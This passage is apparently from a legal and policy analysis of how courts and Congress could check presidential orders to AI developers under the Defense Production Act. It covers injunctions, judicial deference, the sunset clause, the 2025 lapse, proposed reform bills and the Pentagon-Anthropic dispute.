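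The practical issue is how well the courts and Congress could check a president's order to an AI developer under the Defense Production Act.

### Challenging an order in court

A developer that considers a rated order from the Defense Department unlawful can ask Commerce for an exception on grounds of unusual hardship, but the request does not suspend the order. The developer's safest course is to comply under protest, sue in a federal district court and ask for a temporary restraining order, as Charlie Bullock predicted Anthropic would do.

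A restraining order lasts up to 14 days, though the judge can extend it. That gives the court time to consider a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. To get either, the developer must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the public interest and the balance of hardships favor a pause.

The second requirement depends on what the government has ordered. If the department wants only priority access, it pays for the service, and a court would probably treat the developer's other losses as financial. If the department wants the weights or a retrained model, winning in court later may not undo the harm, because officials could already have copied the files or used the model in an operation. A developer would therefore find it easier to get a court to pause an order for weights or retraining than an order for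 priority access.

The government would answer that any pause endangers national security, and judges take this argument seriously. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's restrictions on the Navy's sonar training, largely because it gave great weight to officers' judgment about what the training required.

Courts can still act quickly. A district judge blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills three weeks after it began, and the Supreme Court ruled within eight weeks of the seizure. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in California 27 days after Trump told agencies to stop using its products. Since a company has 15 working days to answer a DO order, a developer could go before a judge before it had supplied anything. It would not have time to do so if it received an emergency order with a six-hour deadline.

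### How far judges defer to the president

The developer's chances in court also depend on who issued the order. If Commerce or the Defense Department issued it, the developer could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. If the president issued it, that law would not apply, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency. In 1994 the Court added that when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, judges cannot review how the president used it.

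The developer could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond the Defense Production Act. It would sue the official who had to carry out the order, as the steel companies sued Truman's Secretary of Commerce. But it could no longer argue that the order was unreasonable.

This gives a president a reason to issue the order himself rather than through a department. He could claim that the limits in Commerce's regulations do not bind him, and courts would review the order more narrowly.

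Judges have rarely had to examine a presidential finding under Title I. The clearest guidance comes from a case under section 721, which covers foreign investment. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the president's findings in such cases, and the D.C. Circuit did not consider whether Ralls was a threat. But in 2014 it held that the government had violated the company's right to due process by not letting it see and answer the unclassified evidence.

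Title I does not bar judicial review, so a developer could argue that Congress expected courts to examine findings made under it. A developer ordered to hand over its model weights could at least ask for a chance to see and answer the evidence behind the order.

A judge would probably accept a president's finding that a model matters to national defense, but would decide independently what "allocate" means. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in its tariff ruling, rejecting Trump's reading of the statute without deciding whether the emergencies he had declared were real. Courts are therefore a serious check on an order to retrain a model, because the Act's meaning is in dispute there, but they offer little protection against an order for priority access that officials place for a bad reason.

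### Section 709 and public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its final decision. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under that Act from these requirements and sets a simpler process. The agency must allow at least 30 days for comments and respond to them in writing, but it can issue a temporary rule without waiting if the circumstances are urgent and compelling. The exemption does not cover the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions for judicial review.

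The exemption matters less than it seems, because the government can do a great deal without making a regulation. Commerce sent its first compulsory survey to AI developers in January 2024, more than seven months before it asked for public comment on regular reporting. A rated order goes to a single company, which may be the only party outside the government to see it. Public comment would constrain a president who wanted a permanent system, but it would not have delayed an order to Anthropic.

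### The sunset clause and the lapse of 2025

Congress can check these powers by taking no action, because most of the Act expires on a fixed date under section 717, the sunset clause, unless Congress passes an extension. The powers to place rated orders, make allocations and demand information would all expire. The permanent parts include section 707's protection from lawsuits, section 708's voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investment.

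Congress normally needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to restrict a president's powers over his veto. With a sunset clause, either chamber can end the powers by refusing to renew them, which the president cannot veto. But a lapse would also disrupt rated orders for ordinary military supplies, so few members would allow one over a single dispute about AI.

Congress has renewed or amended the Act dozens of times since 1950, according to Neenan and Nicastro. It has usually done so in a separate law, but the last long extension was part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. That extension expired on September 30, 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and the powers lapsed until November 12, when the law that reopened the government also renewed the Act. The lapse seems to have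 resulted from the budget fight, not from any objection to how presidents had used the Act.

Some of the Act's effects would survive a lapse. Section 717 lets the parties carry out contracts made under the Act before it expired, so a developer that had already accepted a rated order would still have to supply the service. It is less clear whether that order would keep its priority over other customers' orders. An allocation order is less likely to remain binding because it is not a contract. Under a general law on expired statutes, the government can still punish violations committed before the lapse.

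Reporting duties are more exposed to a lapse in the Act. If Commerce had finalized the AI reporting rule it proposed in 2024 and Trump had left it in place, developers' quarterly notices would have been due on October 15, 2025, during the lapse. The rule would have remained in place, but Commerce would have had no legal power that day to compel developers to answer.

The military could also rely on older laws if the Act lapsed. When it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used such laws to keep giving military orders priority. One was the section of the Selective Service Act that also allows the government to seize plants. That section covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, so it suits missiles better than access to a language model, and it would not help a civilian agency worried about dangerous AI.

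### Whether Congress has renewed the Act

The 2025 renewal of the Defense Production Act lasted until September 30, 2026. On September 2, Trump signed H.R. 6500, which funds the government through December 11, 2026 and extends many programs. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions surface transportation and veterans' programs as examples but does not name the Act. The administration has acted as though the Act is still in force, since Trump invoked it for the oil industry in October and Commerce started its survey of additive manufacturing in November. An extension to December 11 is therefore likely but not certain.

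The House version of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 includes a longer renewal. Representative French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, proposed it in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His text changes "2026" to "2031" in the sunset clause. It does not mention AI or add limits on the president.

The House adopted Hill's renewal of the Act by voice vote in a package of more than 50 amendments, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The package also dealt with banned dietary supplements and helmets for babies with misshapen skulls. Passing a renewal this way gives members little chance to debate how presidents have used the Act.

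The House passed the whole bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, though MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version eight days earlier, citing Trump's military actions involving Iran and the level of spending.

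Congress had still not finished the bill in mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

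A new Democratic majority's influence over the Act could depend on how long the outgoing Congress extends it. If the extension runs to 2031, Democrats would have to pass any restriction over Trump's likely veto. If it lasts only a few months, they could demand conditions in return for the next renewal. Elizabeth Warren, who accused the administration of trying to extort AI companies, would be in line to chair the Senate committee that writes that renewal.

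### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

A more ambitious renewal has stalled. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7688 with members of both parties on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic. The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would extend the expiring powers to 2031 and change many of them. The committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and it then went onto the House calendar. It had no Senate companion by August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June Davidson also offered his reforms as an amendment to the defense bill, but the House adopted Hill's renewal instead. H.R. 7688 will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

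The bill's best-known reform is an emergency condition. The bill puts it in section 101(b), which applies only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service reads the condition more broadly, as allowing the president to use Title I only for a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under the bill's text, a rated order to one developer would not need an emergency, and neither would a demand for safety reports under section 705, which is not in Title I. The condition would probably have made no difference to Biden's reporting duty or to the kind of order Hegseth threatened.

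The bill's requirement of a national emergency would also be easy to meet where it did apply, for example if a president wanted to decide who could buy advanced chips. A president declares a national emergency by signing a proclamation, and Congress can end it against his wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A president might not need to declare a new emergency, because Obama's 2015 emergency over cyberattacks could cover AI-assisted hacking from abroad. The bill does require him to use the powers "to address" the emergency, so a court could reject an order unrelated to it.

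A time limit in the same section would restrict the president more. He could control a civilian market for one year and extend the controls by up to 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential. The controls would end after about 18 months unless he found a way to restart them.

Some less prominent edits could matter more to AI developers. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so an order would have to be necessary to national defense. In section 705 it would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion," the phrase that gives the president most of his freedom to decide what information he needs. A developer could then argue in court that test results on biological weapons were not necessary to administer the Act, and it would have a better chance of winning than it has now.

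The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information or disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000. At $2 per chip per hour, the new maximum would equal the cost of using 100,000 chips for half an hour.

All lawsuits challenging actions under the Act would have to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Skipping the district court would shorten a case by removing one level of appeal, but the district court is where a company can most easily gather evidence and question witnesses. Anthropic did better before a district judge in California than before the D.C. Circuit, although the two courts were applying different statutes.

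The bill would also make Defense Production Act regulations subject again to the ordinary rulemaking section of the Administrative Procedure Act, although that section has its own exceptions for military functions and contracts. But agencies could waive their regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies." If officials counted an AI model as one, they could try to waive the rule that lets a company refuse to supply an item it does not sell.

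The bill would give Congress and the public more information about how agencies use these powers. Agencies would have to list all their priority ratings and allocations in annual reports, and officials would have to testify about them. A website would name the companies that received awards and show any priority rating, so an AI developer could not accept a rated contract as quietly as it can today. A new subcommittee would study how emerging technology, including AI, could help defense and industry, but it could not review orders to developers.

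### The reaction to the Anthropic dispute

In response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, planned an amendment to the Act that would stop agencies from punishing AI companies over disagreements, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that the amendment failed in committee. One member objected that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not try to do so in that amendment.

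As these reports describe it, the amendment would have prohibited the blacklisting of Anthropic, but it would not clearly have prevented the government from compelling the company to work on the government's terms, which the Act might allow.

Congress could also use its control of spending, but that is a better check on subsidies than on orders. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, the Congressional Research Service reports, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion more for fiscal 2027. Denying that money would stop many factory projects, but it would do less to prevent the government from demanding reports or ordering a developer to halt a training run, because those actions cost the government very little.

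### A power that changes hands

Even if these checks stopped every unlawful order, the Act would not be a dependable way to restrain AI developers, because each new president receives the same powers and can use them for a different purpose. Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months. Thirteen months after Trump revoked it, his defense secretary was threatening to use the Act to loosen a developer's limits.

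A developer has little reason to build a safety program around an order that the next president may cancel. It may wait instead, especially if an election is near. It also has a reason to challenge in court even orders it agrees with. If a court let one president require developers to train models to refuse questions about biological weapons, the next president could cite that ruling to defend an order to remove a model's refusal to select targets.

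Some uses of the Act survive changes of government. The Defense Department has placed rated orders under presidents of both parties, because each president wanted the military to get its supplies on time and companies knew what to expect under permanent regulations. In January 2025, AI reporting had neither support from presidents of both parties nor permanent regulations. A final regulation would have been harder to abandon than an executive order, since repealing it would have required another round of public comment. But a president who disliked the rule could have stopped enforcing it.

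The Defense Production Act gives the president powers but almost never requires him to use them, so a citizen who thinks a model is dangerous cannot sue to make him demand a report or issue an order. A stable check on developers would need a law that imposed duties on them directly, named an agency to enforce those duties and remained in force until Congress repealed it.

Congress could limit the president's power by adapting a rule already in the Act. Section 104 prevents the government from using Title I to make anyone help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a cabinet-level official authorizes it. Congress could write a similar rule for orders that would change an AI model's safeguards, and could require the president to give Congress the reasons for them.

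The next renewal will show whether Congress wants any such limit. If Congress changes only the expiry date, lawsuits will be the main protection against misuse of the Act. The most informative lawsuit would challenge an order that the president had signed himself. The judge's response to a request for a restraining order would show within days whether courts will examine the president's reasons. It will take years to learn whether the Act can restrain developers over the long term, because the best evidence would be a reporting requirement that one political party imposed and the other kept.
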